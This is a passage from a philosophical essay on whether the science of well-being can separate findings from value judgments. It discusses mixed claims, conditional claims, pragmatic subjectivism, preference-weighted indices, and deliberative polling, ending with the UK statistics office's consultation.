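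The abstract calls this a "thin" measure. Alexandrova holds that well-being is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and that what it covers depends on the context. A thin measure leaves open what belongs in a good life, and it is cheap to use and easy to explain to a government minister. But the question isn't entirely neutral, because its wording makes people think more about power and wealth. Researchers also can't test a single question for invariance in the usual way, because the tests compare several items with each other. The *World Happiness Report* therefore gives up local meaning for a comparability that the standard tests cannot confirm.

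The abstract proposes adding a few explicitly evaluative dimensions to the ladder and reporting them side by side. Its author accepts that the result would be less comparable and harder to communicate. Someone would still have to choose the dimensions, and if researchers kept only those that passed invariance tests, they might drop the most local ones, as Sortheix and Weber dropped calm. But readers could at least see which values the measure includes and argue about them.

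## Can findings about well-being be separated from the value judgments in them?

Researchers can deal with the values in a measure of well-being by showing readers what they are. More ambitiously, they could try to keep those values out of their findings by reporting what raises and lowers each measure and letting other people say which measure matters. An AI that learned from such reports would seem to learn only facts. Philosophers have debated whether this separation is possible, mostly in response to Alexandrova, who thinks that scientists of well-being can't achieve it and shouldn't try.

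### Mixed claims

Alexandrova calls a claim mixed if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis that one thing causes another, or that the two are statistically related.
2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment, which may be moral, prudential, political or aesthetic.

"Unemployment lowers well-being" meets both conditions. Researchers can test it against data and might find it false, but first they have to define well-being, which takes a judgment about prudential value. They also have to decide who counts as unemployed, since students and pensioners have no jobs either. Official statistics usually count only people who have recently looked for work, which leaves out someone who has stopped applying because nobody will hire him. Whether he should count depends on what makes a lack of work involuntary, which Alexandrova regards as an ethical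 and political question. In "Living in East Saint Louis harms health", by contrast, only health involves a value judgment, because where a person lives is an ordinary fact.

A researcher may make the value judgment deliberately, by choosing a measure because she thinks it captures well-being better than the alternatives, or she may just use the questionnaire that the founders of her research programme chose. Alexandrova counts the researcher's claims as mixed in both cases, because a researcher who follows the founders' procedure accepts their judgment without stating it.

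Mixed claims usually contain thick concepts, such as well-being. The term "thick concept" goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* contrasts these with thin concepts like "good". Calling a woman courageous both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk, while calling her good praises her without describing her much. The descriptive part limits how people can use a thick word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that a bad act is not selfish unless the person gives herself some priority over others. Similarly, saying that a person is doing well implies that she is healthy to some degree and is not depressed or lonely.

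Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated, and about whether such concepts refer to anything real. Alexandrova tries to avoid both disputes. Someone who believes in moral facts can take the claim that poverty causes heart disease literally, while someone who doesn't can treat it as a convenient way of speaking. Both still need to know what scientists should do with such claims.

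A claim can be mixed even if its wording contains no value judgment. The philosopher of science Tim Lewens gives an example from the pandemic in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* (2025). Public Health England at first recorded any death after a positive test as a COVID-19 death, but its daily reports later counted only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. One of the agency's directors explained that it chose the original method to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic. The officials had judged that counting too many deaths would be a less serious mistake than counting too few. But once they settled on a definition, anyone could count the deaths without sharing that judgment.

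Diener's scale is similar. Adding up the five answers requires no opinion about the good life, and two researchers who disagree about it will get the same total. The value judgment comes in when one of them says that the total shows how well a person's life is going. So the research does seem to have a factual part that we could separate from the rest.

### Other ways in which values enter science

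Alexandrova lists six more familiar roles for values in science, in order to show that mixed claims are different. In a study of unemployment and well-being, they could look like this:

- Researchers do the study because they value knowledge, or the control over events that it may bring.
- A ministry pays for research on unemployment and not on beetles because it thinks unemployment matters more.
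- Ethical rules limit the methods. The researchers may not sack a random half of a factory's workers to see how they feel.
- If the evidence fits two explanations equally well, values may tip the balance. Unemployment may make people miserable, or miserable people may lose their jobs more often.
- Values affect how much evidence is enough. Alexandrova's example is a drug that may cause heart attacks, where scientists may accept the claim on fairly little evidence because the side effect is so serious.
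- Values can corrupt research, as when someone fakes data or believes what he would like to be true.

Researchers could remove most of these influences and still have a mixed claim. Even with conclusive evidence, blameless methods and complete honesty, they would have to define well-being, which involves a value judgment. The philosopher Hugh Lacey calls scientific claims neutral if they neither presuppose nor support moral, political or similar value judgments, so mixed claims are not neutral in his sense.

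In *Values in science* (2020), the philosopher Uwe Peters doubts that mixed claims are special. He argues that the values behind them set the agenda, just as the ministry's values do. A researcher who defines well-being as life satisfaction is choosing to investigate satisfaction rather than, for example, happiness. Alexandrova had pointed out that someone can have moral reasons to study well-being without making mixed claims. Peters replies that values could still set the agenda whenever researchers do make mixed claims.

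Peters seems right about researchers who report only what they measured. Suppose one psychologist studies life satisfaction because a minister asked her to, and another because she believes that well-being consists in it. They collect the same data, and both can report that unemployed people are less satisfied, so their values have affected only the choice of topic. But if the first psychologist says that unemployment lowers *well-being*, the minister's request gives her no grounds for the claim. She needs a reason to think that satisfaction is at least a large part of well-being, so agenda-setting does not account for everything the mixed claim presupposes. Whether this matters depends on whether researchers could always stop at the narrower report.

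### Nagel's distinction

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel offered a way to stop there. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he distinguished appraising from estimating, which he called "characterising". When people appraise, they endorse an ideal and approve or disapprove of something in its light. When they estimate, they judge only how far something has the features that the ideal calls for. In one of Nagel's examples, a physiologist who finds that an animal has too few red blood cells and classifies it as anaemic is estimating. She can do this without appraising, which would mean adding that anaemia is a bad condition for the animal.

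A researcher who uses the scoring key for Diener's scale to conclude that a woman who scores 9 is extremely dissatisfied is estimating. He is appraising if he endorses satisfaction as the standard of a good life and concludes that she is badly off.

Alexandrova thinks the natural way to follow Nagel is to turn mixed claims into conditional ones. Suppose *T* is a thick concept, *O* is an operationalisation of it, meaning a definition that researchers can measure, and *C* is a claim about causes or correlations. Scientists may then investigate "If *T* is operationalised as *O*, then *C*", but they may not investigate *C* without the condition. The example becomes:

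*If well-being is life satisfaction, then unemployment lowers well-being.*

A hedonist can accept this sentence while denying that life satisfaction matters. The idea that scientists should make only such statements is older than Nagel. John Stuart Mill wrote that a scientific observer shows which means lead to which ends, and that science alone never qualifies him to decide which ends people should pursue.

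Conditional claims have a practical benefit even for someone who does not care about neutrality. Holroyd (*Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, *Erasmus Student Journal of Philosophy*, 2023) imagines an economist who asks people which social class they belong to and finds that class is strongly correlated with how much they save over their lives. If she reports only the correlation, a colleague who defines class by occupation may wrongly use her result to support his own. If she puts her definition in the conclusion, he can see that her result may not apply to class as he defines it, and he has a reason to test his own definition. If occupation turns out to be more closely related to saving, people's work may explain the pattern better than how they see themselves.

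"Unemployment" is a thick concept too, so the example about well-being needs a second condition specifying who counts as unemployed. Holroyd thinks that conclusions with several conditions are workable. He also considers David Ludwig's objection that the conditions would never end. For example, a sociologist who wants to know whether religious people have more friends must define "religious" and "friend", and her definitions will contain other contested words. Holroyd replies that she can benefit from removing some value judgments without removing them all, and that she should start with the main conclusions. This seems right as a defence of the practice, but it leaves some value judgments in the research.

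A conditional claim may also be nearly uninformative. The composite index that Decancq and Neumann applied to the German data includes unemployment as one of its three ingredients, so "If well-being is the composite index, then unemployment lowers well-being" is true by definition, as long as income and health stay the same. A reader who saw the claim without the formula could mistake it for a discovery.

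It is unclear whether Nagel recommended any of this. Peters notes that Nagel's stated aim was only to show that an ethically neutral social science is not impossible. Holroyd answers that Nagel later equates objective science with science that is "value-free and unbiased", so it is fair to read him as recommending it.

### Choosing what follows the "if"

Alexandrova's main objection is that conditional claims move the value judgment into the choice of which definition of well-being to put after the "if". She considers three ways of making this choice, and Peters tries to defend each.

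Scientists could define well-being as the people they study define it. A psychologist would then report, for example, that what a community calls secure attachment promotes what it calls the well-being of children. Alexandrova objects that people within a community disagree about well-being, and that any way of settling the disagreement involves a value judgment. Peters suggests that scientists could use the most common view, or state how many people accept and reject it.

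Reporting how many people hold a view is the better suggestion, because that is an ordinary survey finding. Using the most common view requires deciding who belongs to the community. In Namibia, most people might hold a view of well-being that most Khoekhoe speakers reject. Still, Peters claims only that the scientists' own values would stay out, and they can if the scientists don't also say that the community is right.

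Scientists could also study every view of well-being and find out what causes it if it is a good balance of feelings, if it is life satisfaction, and if it is a sense of flourishing. Alexandrova asks why they should stop at the three views that psychologists happen to favour. Other traditions have understood well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. Nobody can study all these views, and choosing some means judging which are more plausible.

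Peters replies that a scientist might pick a definition just because nobody has studied it yet, out of a scientific motive to explore a subject thoroughly. But as far as anyone knows, nobody has studied what causes well-being defined as owning many hats, and no psychologist would, because owning hats is not a serious candidate for what makes life go well. A scientist looking for neglected definitions must first decide which ones deserve attention, and that takes the kind of judgment Peters hoped to avoid. Peters also replies that Nagel would not object to values influencing the choice of definition, since Nagel thought that social scientists could choose topics because of their own cultural values and still investigate them objectively. This is plausible for a single study but less reassuring for a whole field, because anyone who relies on the field can only find out about the definitions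 that somebody chose to study.

The third way is to have scientists handle the facts and philosophers or democratic decision-makers handle the values. Alexandrova thinks a follower of Nagel would most likely propose this. But value judgments come up throughout the research, not only at the beginning, so scientists would have to keep going back to the philosophers. Psychologists who define well-being as authentic happiness need an account of authenticity. Researchers who study children have to say which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Those who study divorce have to decide whether to measure only loneliness in the first months or also how people cope years later, which depends on whether they see divorce only as a loss or also as a chance to change.

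Alexandrova objects that leaving value judgments to philosophers and politicians would waste what scientists learn about values from studying facts. Her objection isn't about inconvenience, since a laboratory could hire a philosopher. Developmental psychologists, for example, think attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what life in an orphanage does to children. Peters replies that nobody has to waste this knowledge, because philosophers and politicians will make value judgments badly unless they listen to scientists who know more. Holroyd adds that scientists could still explain in their articles why they prefer one definition, as long as they leave that preference out of their conclusions.

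These replies largely answer the complaint about waste, but they depend on philosophers, politicians and scientists being able to pass value judgments to one another. Winsberg (2025), in *Managing Values in Science*, argues against this assumption, which he finds in many proposals for handling values in science. Under these proposals, members of the public or experts on ethics could hand scientists the relevant values, as if in an envelope, or scientists could hand their own to a policymaker. Winsberg thinks values cannot in practice be packaged this way. Well-being research gives his view some support. The European researchers dropped the question about feeling calm while analysing the answers, because it caused problems for their statistical model. A philosopher who had approved their definition of positive feeling beforehand would probably not have foreseen the problem.

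### Does science start after the definitions?

Peters also questions the step from "the definition rests on values" to "the science rests on values". The second follows from the first only if defining concepts is part of science, and someone could hold that science starts once the definitions are in place. Scientists would then test claims relative to a definition, and the results would hold whether or not they agreed with the values behind it. Peters doesn't insist on this view, but he argues that to reject it, Alexandrova needs a view about what counts as science, which is itself partly a value judgment.

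Holroyd finds the picture artificial because it would put the choice of research questions, and perhaps even the weighing of evidence and the publication of results, outside science, though scientists do all these things as part of their work and nobody else does them. Lewens gives an example in which settling a definition is itself the research. Biologists use several definitions of a species, and conservation organisations protect animals partly according to their species. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature began to treat African elephants as two species instead of one. It had listed the single species as vulnerable, but it listed the forest elephant as critically endangered and the savanna elephant as endangered.

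In a 2012 paper, Frankham and colleagues compared definitions of a species by how well each would conserve biodiversity. They argued against counting any recognisably distinct line of descent as a species. Small populations that people have cut off from each other can come to look distinct, and conservationists who regard them as separate species may not let them interbreed, even if they will die out otherwise. Frankham and his colleagues were doing biology, and they used the value of biodiversity as a reason for choosing a definition. Much of well-being science is also about definitions, since psychologists spend whole papers arguing for one scale over another.

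For someone deciding whether to rely on a finding, the boundaries of science matter less than Peters's argument suggests. Even if someone outside science supplies the definition of well-being, the finding that unemployment lowers well-being still depends on the value judgment in that definition.

The testing that follows the definition can still be impartial, and this is the part of Nagel's view that holds up best. Risjord, Khalifa and Millson (2025) defend it in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality* using the concept of hypersegregation. American sociologists introduced this term for cities where Black residents are highly segregated in several ways at once, for example because they live in neighbourhoods that are almost entirely Black and lie close together. Risjord and colleagues accept that description and evaluation blend in the meaning of a thick concept. But they distinguish the definition,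 which gives the concept its meaning, from the indicators, which provide evidence that it applies. They argue that the evaluation in the meaning does not affect how the indicators work, so scientists can and should test mixed claims impartially.

Alexandrova partly agrees with her critics. She rejects a strict rule that values should have no influence on which findings scientists accept, because the choice of a definition excludes some findings from the start. But she thinks values should play no further part in the result once researchers have settled the measures, the methods and the standard of evidence. If unemployed people turn out to be as satisfied as everyone else, a psychologist who chose to measure satisfaction must report that, however strongly she believes that unemployment is bad. Alexandrova and her critics therefore disagree mainly about what scientists should do before and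 after the test.

### Inattention and imposition

Alexandrova sees two dangers in mixed claims about well-being, inattention and imposition. Inattention is failing to notice the value judgments in one's own research, as the Treasury economist did in equating evaluation with cost-benefit analysis. Imposition happens when scientists base their research on a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Her example is the proposal by Kahneman and others to judge a nation's well-being by its citizens' feelings alone. Citizens may object that a nation doing well should also be kind, just, or able to sustain its way of life.

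Alexandrova thinks the usual safeguards against bias are too general to prevent these mistakes. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that science becomes objective when scientists with many perspectives criticise each other's assumptions in public. But well-being science already contains many perspectives, and its researchers still often overlook the value judgments in their measures. Alexandrova concludes that the field needs its own rules. Her main rule is that when the choice of values affects the result, the people concerned should help make that choice.

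Peters thinks conditional claims already prevent both mistakes. If a scientist states at the beginning and in her conclusions that she has studied well-being only as life satisfaction, neither she nor her readers will forget it. And if scientists never claim that one definition is the best, they can't impose it on anyone. He adds that conditional claims are still mixed claims by Alexandrova's definition, since a scientist may choose to study life satisfaction because of a value judgment. He thinks Alexandrova is wrong to say that existing accounts of objectivity can't accommodate mixed claims, because Nagel's does.

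His argument about inattention is convincing for scientists, but journalists and ministers prefer short sentences and are more likely to drop the condition, so a finding about what happens "if well-being is life satisfaction" easily becomes a finding about well-being. The scientist can't fully control this, but she can make it less likely by using the narrower term. "Unemployment lowers life satisfaction" is almost as short as the mixed claim and has no condition to leave out.

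Conditional claims give less protection against imposition. Suppose a government funds only research on life satisfaction and bases its policies on the results. No scientist has claimed that satisfaction is the whole of well-being, and every published conclusion is conditional. Citizens still live under policies based on a standard that many of them may reject, and they have no findings about the things they care about more. Peters discusses a similar case in a footnote, where a small elite studies well-being only according to an obscure theory. He accepts that this would be open to valid moral criticism but denies that the research would be less objective. If objectivity concerns only whether the findings are true on the stated definition, he is right, and the complaint is about power over what gets studied. But his reply does not remove the danger Alexandrova had in mind, because accurate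 findings can contribute to it.

Holroyd thinks that scientists should make their claims conditional because it makes for better science. But he also thinks that science would remain value-laden, because scientists would still have to choose which conditional claims to study. He recommends a version of Alexandrova's public deliberation for making that choice. This seems the most reasonable position in the exchange. Alexandrova's criticisms are reasons to doubt that conditional claims will make science value-free, but they are not good reasons for scientists to leave their definitions out of their conclusions.

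### Psychologists who claim to be neutral

Many well-being researchers say that their science is already neutral. In *Positive psychology is value-laden* (2021), Prinzing examines this claim in positive psychology, the field that Seligman founded to study strengths and flourishing. Seligman and Diener wrote in 2004 that social science should be "descriptive and not prescriptive", but in the same article they recommended that policymakers use measures of well-being in place of economic measures. Seligman had earlier described the field's subject as "what makes life most worth living", and he opened a later popular book by promising that it would help the reader to flourish. Prinzing thinks that statements like these are too common in the field to dismiss as slips.

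Prinzing considers two ways in which psychologists could defend their neutrality. One is to say that they only report what people value. Diener similarly argued that researchers should let people define well-being for themselves. But his measure of subjective well-being includes pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which assumes that feelings matter to everyone. Prinzing mentions the millions of people who visit the former camp at Auschwitz expecting to feel terrible, because they think the experience is an important part of a full and meaningful life.

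Researchers could drop the questions about feelings and ask people only how satisfied they are, but this also fails some people by their own standards. A woman who believes that only pleasant feelings are good for her may have enjoyed most of the past year but found the last two weeks dull. Because recent experiences weigh heavily in memory, she may report that her life is not going very well, although by her own theory it is. Respondents also finish Diener's scale in seconds, and their answers may not reflect what they would say after thinking about it. Prinzing adds that the approach rests on a value judgment about how society should be, namely that everyone should be free to decide what a good life is. That view is popular in liberal democracies.

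The other defence is to give up the word "well-being" and study only happiness, understood as a psychological state. Prinzing replies that the ordinary concept of happiness is also evaluative. In experiments by Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, people rated someone with the same psychological states as happier if that person lived a morally good life. Psychologists could introduce a technical definition that leaves out the evaluation, as physicists do for light. But people care about happiness in a way they don't care about light, and they will take a finding about "happiness" to be about the thing they care about. Prinzing thinks that if the technical definition is too far from the ordinary concept, psychologists are studying something else.

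This objection is weaker than the others. A psychologist who set out to study tension has not changed the subject when she reports that commuters feel tense more often, and many people want to know about tension. Narrow findings like this one can be neutral. Prinzing makes a stronger point when he says that a field that made only such claims would have given up its purpose. Psychologists founded positive psychology to find out what makes life go well, and readers buy its books for that reason.

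Prinzing wants researchers to state their values as plainly as their statistical methods, and to give reasons for them. They might write that they chose a certain construct because they believe it is an important part of well-being, and then explain why. As a warning, he points out that American psychiatrists used to list homosexuality as a disorder. He does not blame them for making a value judgment, since nobody can classify disorders without one. He thinks the mistake lasted because nobody seriously questioned the judgment for so long. Nagel would have psychologists leave open whether well-being is life satisfaction, while Prinzing would have them say that it is, or partly is, and defend the claim.

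### Asserting the "if"

The claim "if well-being is life satisfaction, then unemployment lowers well-being" can be read in two ways, and it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. The condition may mean "if we use the word 'well-being' for life satisfaction in this study". Anyone can make that true by deciding to use the word that way, and the whole claim then means only that unemployment lowers life satisfaction. Or the condition may mean "if life satisfaction is what makes a life go well for the person who lives it", which no decision about words can make true. A reader who accepts the condition in the first sense and draws a conclusion in the second has been misled, even if every sentence in the paper was accurate.

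Written out, the argument that would lead to a mixed claim is:

1. If well-being consists in life satisfaction, then unemployment lowers well-being.
2. Well-being consists in life satisfaction.
3. So unemployment lowers well-being.

Surveys can support the first premise, but the second is the value judgment, and someone who refuses to assert it can't use this argument to reach the conclusion. She could still reach it if the finding held across all plausible definitions of well-being, but deciding which definitions are plausible also takes judgment.

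In the German data, the choice between the composite index and equivalent income determined whether the worst off were mainly unemployed or mainly disabled. A minister who accepted both findings would still have to decide which measure better reflects how people's lives are going before she knew whom to help. She would also have to make the moral judgment that the worst off should come first. An AI that had learned what follows from each definition of well-being, but had made neither judgment, would have no basis for recommending anything.

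Sometimes the person asking for advice can supply the "if". If a man says he wants to be more satisfied with his life, a psychologist can tell him what tends to make people more satisfied without judging his goal. But her advice is only about how to get what he wants. Lonnie wanted a glass of milk, and following good advice about where to buy one would have made him worse. To say that satisfaction would be good for the man, the psychologist has to agree with him about its value.

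The right "if" may also depend on who is asking. In a review of Alexandrova's 2017 book, *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, Besser describes Alexandrova's example of Masha, who is pregnant and slips on an icy pavement. A passer-by who asks how Masha is wants to know whether she has hurt herself. A close friend who asks at a dinner party wants to know how she is coping with her insecure job. A social worker wants to know whether she will be able to support her child. Alexandrova takes such cases to suggest that different standards of well-being may be right in different contexts. Besser doubts that philosophical theories are unaffected by this. For example, Alexandrova rules out hedonism as an account of children's well-being, and Besser asks whether that shows something is wrong with hedonism itself. If Alexandrova is right about contexts, a social worker could say that well-being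 is a matter of security and support without contradicting the friend. But she would still be making a claim about what matters for Masha in that situation, and Masha might disagree.

None of this makes the assertion arbitrary. The philosopher Heather Douglas has warned that scientists who used values as evidence would be engaging in wishful thinking, and she is right that a psychologist's hopes are not evidence of whether unemployed people are satisfied. But Lewens, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, points out that making a good ethical argument is not wishful thinking. How much rats will suffer and how many people a vaccine may help are relevant to whether to test it on rats, but how cute the rats are is not. The claim that well-being consists in life satisfaction is open to the same kind of argument. Its defenders can say that it respects people's own judgment of their lives,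 while its critics can point to the widows near Calcutta, who expected so little that they hardly complained about their health.

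## Can the people being studied choose the standard?

So far, researchers have mostly weighed arguments like these and chosen a standard themselves. But the people they study, such as widows and the unemployed, have their own views about what makes a life go well, and they have more at stake. Letting them choose would reduce the danger of imposition, in which scientists apply a standard that people have good reason to reject. Researchers could defer to what each person values, infer the importance of different goods from people's choices, or invite the public to discuss measures and help design them.

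### Deferring to each person's values

Life satisfaction scales seem to defer to people, because respondents judge their lives by their own ideals. Some supporters think this makes satisfaction the most democratic measure available, but Alexandrova disagrees. In Hear This Idea's *Anna Alexandrova on Measuring Well-Being and Alternatives to Technocracy*, which accompanies a podcast interview, she points out that a satisfaction score sums up how well someone thinks she is doing, but not what she thinks matters. If a tenant in a damp flat rates her life 4 out of 10, the score doesn't show whether she minds the damp, her loneliness or the way the council treats its tenants. A government that only wanted to raise the score could offer her therapy so that she minded the damp less, and Alexandrova worries that politicians would do this instead of improving housing.

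In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) ask which view of well-being a government should adopt when it tries to make its citizens' lives go better. They answer that it should not assume any view, and should instead promote what the people it wants to benefit see as good for them. For hedonists that means pleasure, and for Aristotelians excellence. Suppose a council offers a demanding evening course that leaves its students tired and often frustrated. By this standard, the course may benefit a woman who thinks a good life consists in developing her abilities, and do nothing for her neighbour who thinks it consists in feeling good.

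Haybron and Tiberius call their view pragmatic subjectivism. Its standard is a person's "personal welfare values", the values she sees as bearing on her own well-being. They choose values over preferences because values are more robust. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes she did not has a preference for the cigarette, but she may value her health. On this view, a government should go by what she values.

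In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch reports two of the reasons Haybron and Tiberius give for deferring to people. The first is that governments should be able to justify a policy from the point of view of those it will benefit. The second is that nobody has independent access to what is actually good for people, so pooling individuals' own views is the best guide we have. They accept that the resulting policies will sometimes promote things that are not good for people.

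The widow near Calcutta shows how this could happen. She may value her health even though she has stopped complaining about it, in which case pragmatic subjectivism will serve her better than a satisfaction survey. But she may also have learned to think that a good widow eats last, and may see this as part of living well. A government that deferred to her values would then leave her hungry. Haybron and Tiberius could reply that an official who overrules her needs to know what is good for her better than she does. In this case he probably does, since hardly any theory of well-being counts hunger as good for her, but he would be relying on those theories and not on her values.

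Deference also rests on a value judgment. Haybron and Tiberius derive it from "widely accepted principles of respect for persons", which are moral principles. A government that defers avoids a judgment about prudential value but makes one about how it ought to treat people. The believers whom Krys and colleagues describe, who think that people easily forget the right path, might say that a government fails its citizens by letting each define her own good. Haybron and Tiberius may well be right that most people accept the principles, at least in liberal democracies. But wide acceptance is a fact about moral opinion, so deference is an odd choice for someone who turned to well-being science to avoid relying on moral opinion.

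Hersch doubts that anyone can apply pragmatic subjectivism without a theory of well-being. A nurse may value her patients' recovery, her daughter's happiness, fair elections and her own peace of mind. Only the values that bear on her own well-being count, so an official has to separate them from the rest. He could use a theory of well-being to do this, but pragmatic subjectivism is meant to work without one.

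The official could ask the nurse to sort her values herself. The definition suggests this, since it refers to what she *sees* as bearing on her well-being. But he would have to explain what he means by "well-being", and she may never have separated her own good from her daughter's. In *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy* (2012), an earlier version of their paper, Haybron and Tiberius concede that there is no canonical way to find out what people value, and that the answer will often be somewhat indeterminate.

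Their best defence is that the main theories agree in practice about what matters most for most people, and that most people value those things too. Hersch accepts that his objection does not arise if policymakers stick to such cases. But in these cases the findings hold whichever standard is used, so nobody needs to choose one.

Hersch proposes a compromise. For policy purposes, he would treat well-being as "endorsed veridical experiences", meaning experiences that a person endorses and that are of something real. The person in Nozick's experience machine would not be doing well on this account, because her friends and novel do not exist. Hersch says the account need not be strictly correct, only useful for choosing policies that supporters of different theories can accept. Using it would mean overruling anyone who would happily enter the machine, and he acknowledges that it draws on theories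 of well-being.

### Letting choices set the weights

In practice, Haybron and Tiberius recommend that a government's headline measures include subjective well-being, because people value it so widely and deeply, and perhaps other things that people value. Economists have tried to find out what those other things are, and how much each matters, by asking people to choose between them. The most ambitious attempt is by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. They assume that a person's utility *u* depends on a set of "fundamental aspects" of her life, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, such as her health and her freedom. If these change a little, her utility changes by approximately

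Δ*u* ≈ Σⱼ (∂*u*/∂*w*ⱼ) × Δ*w*ⱼ

The weight on aspect *j* in the index is its marginal utility, ∂*u*/∂*w*ⱼ, which is how much a small improvement in that aspect adds to her utility. Economists can use market prices as weights when they add up consumption, because a shopper who buys some of everything ends up valuing a little more of each good in proportion to its price. Friendship and peace of mind have no prices, so the researchers estimated the weights from people's choices.

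They began by compiling a list of 136 aspects of well-being from major works in philosophy, psychology and economics, existing survey questions, and discussions among themselves and with colleagues. Of these, 113 concern the individual's own life, such as "your health", and 23 concern a whole society, such as equality of opportunity.

More than 4,600 American adults, a varied but not representative sample, then answered an online survey. Each saw 30 scenarios, 11 of them personal decisions and the rest votes on national policy. In a personal scenario, respondents chose between two options that would affect their lives differently over the next four years. A table listed two, three, four or six aspects and showed which option would be slightly, somewhat or much higher on each, and respondents had to imagine that everything else was the same. Benjamin and colleagues picked the aspects and the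 size of the differences at random so that they could estimate each aspect's effect separately.

Suppose people choose between slightly better health and much higher social status. If most choose health, they value a small gain in health more than a large gain in status, so health should have a much greater weight. With enough choices like this, a statistical model can estimate a weight for every aspect on the list.

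Happiness, life satisfaction and health were among the aspects with the highest weights. Several aspects that surveys measure less often had weights at least as high. They fall into four groups:

- family, including its well-being, its happiness and the quality of its relationships
- security, both financial and physical, and about life and the future in general
- values, meaning morality and a sense of meaning in life
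- options, meaning freedom of choice and the resources to use it

When respondents voted on policies for the whole nation, they also gave high weights to political rights, other people's morality, and compassion towards the poor and others who struggle. Most of these results held across demographic groups and political orientations.

The results support Haybron and Tiberius's recommendation to include subjective well-being but count against using it alone, as the *World Happiness Report* does when it ranks countries by the ladder. Social status ranked very low, although the top of the ladder makes many people think about power and wealth. People may care little about status, or may not like to admit that they care. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences can be misleading when one option is more socially desirable.

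They describe their approach as "super-liberal", because the weights come only from what respondents say they prefer, and they think it would be paternalistic to rely on experts instead. But experts still make several decisions:

- They write the list. Benjamin and colleagues used only English-language sources, and ugly aims such as racist ones are mostly absent. They broke religion down into fifteen aspects that many non-religious people also value, and a believer might object that this leaves out what matters most to her.
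- They decide which aspects overlap. If an index includes happiness and also something that matters mainly because it makes people happy, it counts the same benefit twice.
- They decide whose choices to combine. The main results pool all respondents, so a contented hermit's index would give family the same weight as everyone else's. Benjamin and colleagues say that governments should avoid this.
- They decide how to add up the well-being of different people, which the method leaves open.

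The weights also apply only to small changes, because what people want more of depends on what they already have. In an invented example, a man rates his health and his friendships at 5 each, and at those levels he values a small improvement in either equally. He takes a job that raises his health to 9 but lowers his friendships to 2. An index with equal weights rises from 10 to 11. But if he cares more about each good the scarcer it becomes, he may be worse off, and the index would need new weights to show it. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that governments repeat the survey regularly, as they do for prices. They also point out that a fall in the index is more informative than a rise. As long as people prefer a balance of goods to an extreme, a fall always means that the person is worse off.

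The method also assumes that people's choices show what is good for them. Hersch discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that choices are evidence of this only if the person has true beliefs about the options, judges her own well-being competently, and is aiming at it. The survey partly meets the first condition by telling respondents what each option would do, but they may still misjudge what the differences would be like to live with. The third condition is the most doubtful, because someone may choose the option that is better for her family or her morals even if it leaves her worse off, and the index would then record her sacrifice as a gain in well-being.

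Benjamin and colleagues assume that stated preferences are unbiased, and accept that this is "surely wrong". But they suggest that choices between abstract options may be a better guide to well-being than real choices, because people have time to think and may leave out preferences they disapprove of. This is the economists' idea of "clean" preferences, except that respondents decide for themselves what to leave out.

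### Three rules for value-laden science

A respondent in a choice experiment can't ask why an aspect is missing, hear what others think or change her mind after an argument. Alexandrova criticises well-being policy that "does well-being at people, not with people". In the paper that introduced mixed claims, she proposes three rules to prevent imposition and inattention, which is the failure to notice the value judgments in one's own research.

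The rule against inattention is to make value assumptions explicit. Sometimes a researcher can do this with one sentence in the methods section, saying that the study assumes well-being consists in a favourable balance of emotions. It is harder when no theory lies behind a measure. Some indices of child well-being combine statistics such as infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance. Nobody thinks a child's well-being consists in these things, but the researchers who use the indices usually don't say what it does consist in. Alexandrova thinks they should be able to, at least in outline. They should also acknowledge that other researchers start from different assumptions, and that the disagreement is partly about values and not just about which measure is more convenient.

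Researchers should then check whether the finding holds under different views about those values, as findings about severe neglect in childhood do. Alexandrova says that this robustness gives a claim "objectivity on the cheap", and that scientists who find it can stop there.

If the finding is not robust, researchers should consult the people concerned. Alexandrova suggests adapting the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A representative sample of the public meets in small groups to discuss a policy question, such as whether to have a minimum wage. Scholars brief the participants beforehand, trained moderators keep the discussion respectful, and the organisers compare participants' opinions before and after. In Alexandrova's version, the participants would discuss the advantages of several definitions of well-being. The participants would include scholars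 of different approaches, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it, and a representative sample of the people the resulting policies will affect.

Alexandrova objects to borrowing a community's definition of well-being because any way of settling the community's disagreements involves a value judgment. Her own objection also applies to a deliberative poll. Suppose that after a long discussion 40 of 100 participants want to measure life satisfaction, 35 want hedonic balance and 25 want a list of goods, and that everyone in the last group has hedonic balance as their second choice. Life satisfaction wins if the largest group decides, but hedonic balance wins a run-off between the top two by 60 to 40.

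Alexandrova would let the participants choose the voting rules, but they would then need a way to make that choice, so the problem remains. This doesn't defeat her proposal, because she wants people to have good reasons to trust the values in the science, not to remove those values. A fair procedure can provide those reasons even to people who lose the vote. She also says that the result deserves trust at least from those who have been heard and whose views are "admissible in a democracy". Somebody therefore has to decide which views are inadmissible, and the deliberation can't settle this because the decision is supposed to govern the deliberation.

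She acknowledges that organisers must decide how many scientists to invite, how to reach a consensus, and how to stop powerful participants from dominating. Such exercises would be expensive and might achieve little. She leaves open whether they are a rational bet, but thinks it would be wrong not to try.

### The UK consultation

Her main example is an inquiry called "What matters to you?", which the UK's Office for National Statistics conducted between 2010 and 2012. The office published its proposed measures of national well-being, grouped into domains of life, and asked whether the domains gave a complete picture, whether each had the right scope, and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was about right. People could respond to an online questionnaire, which the office advertised on its website, in letters and at public events.

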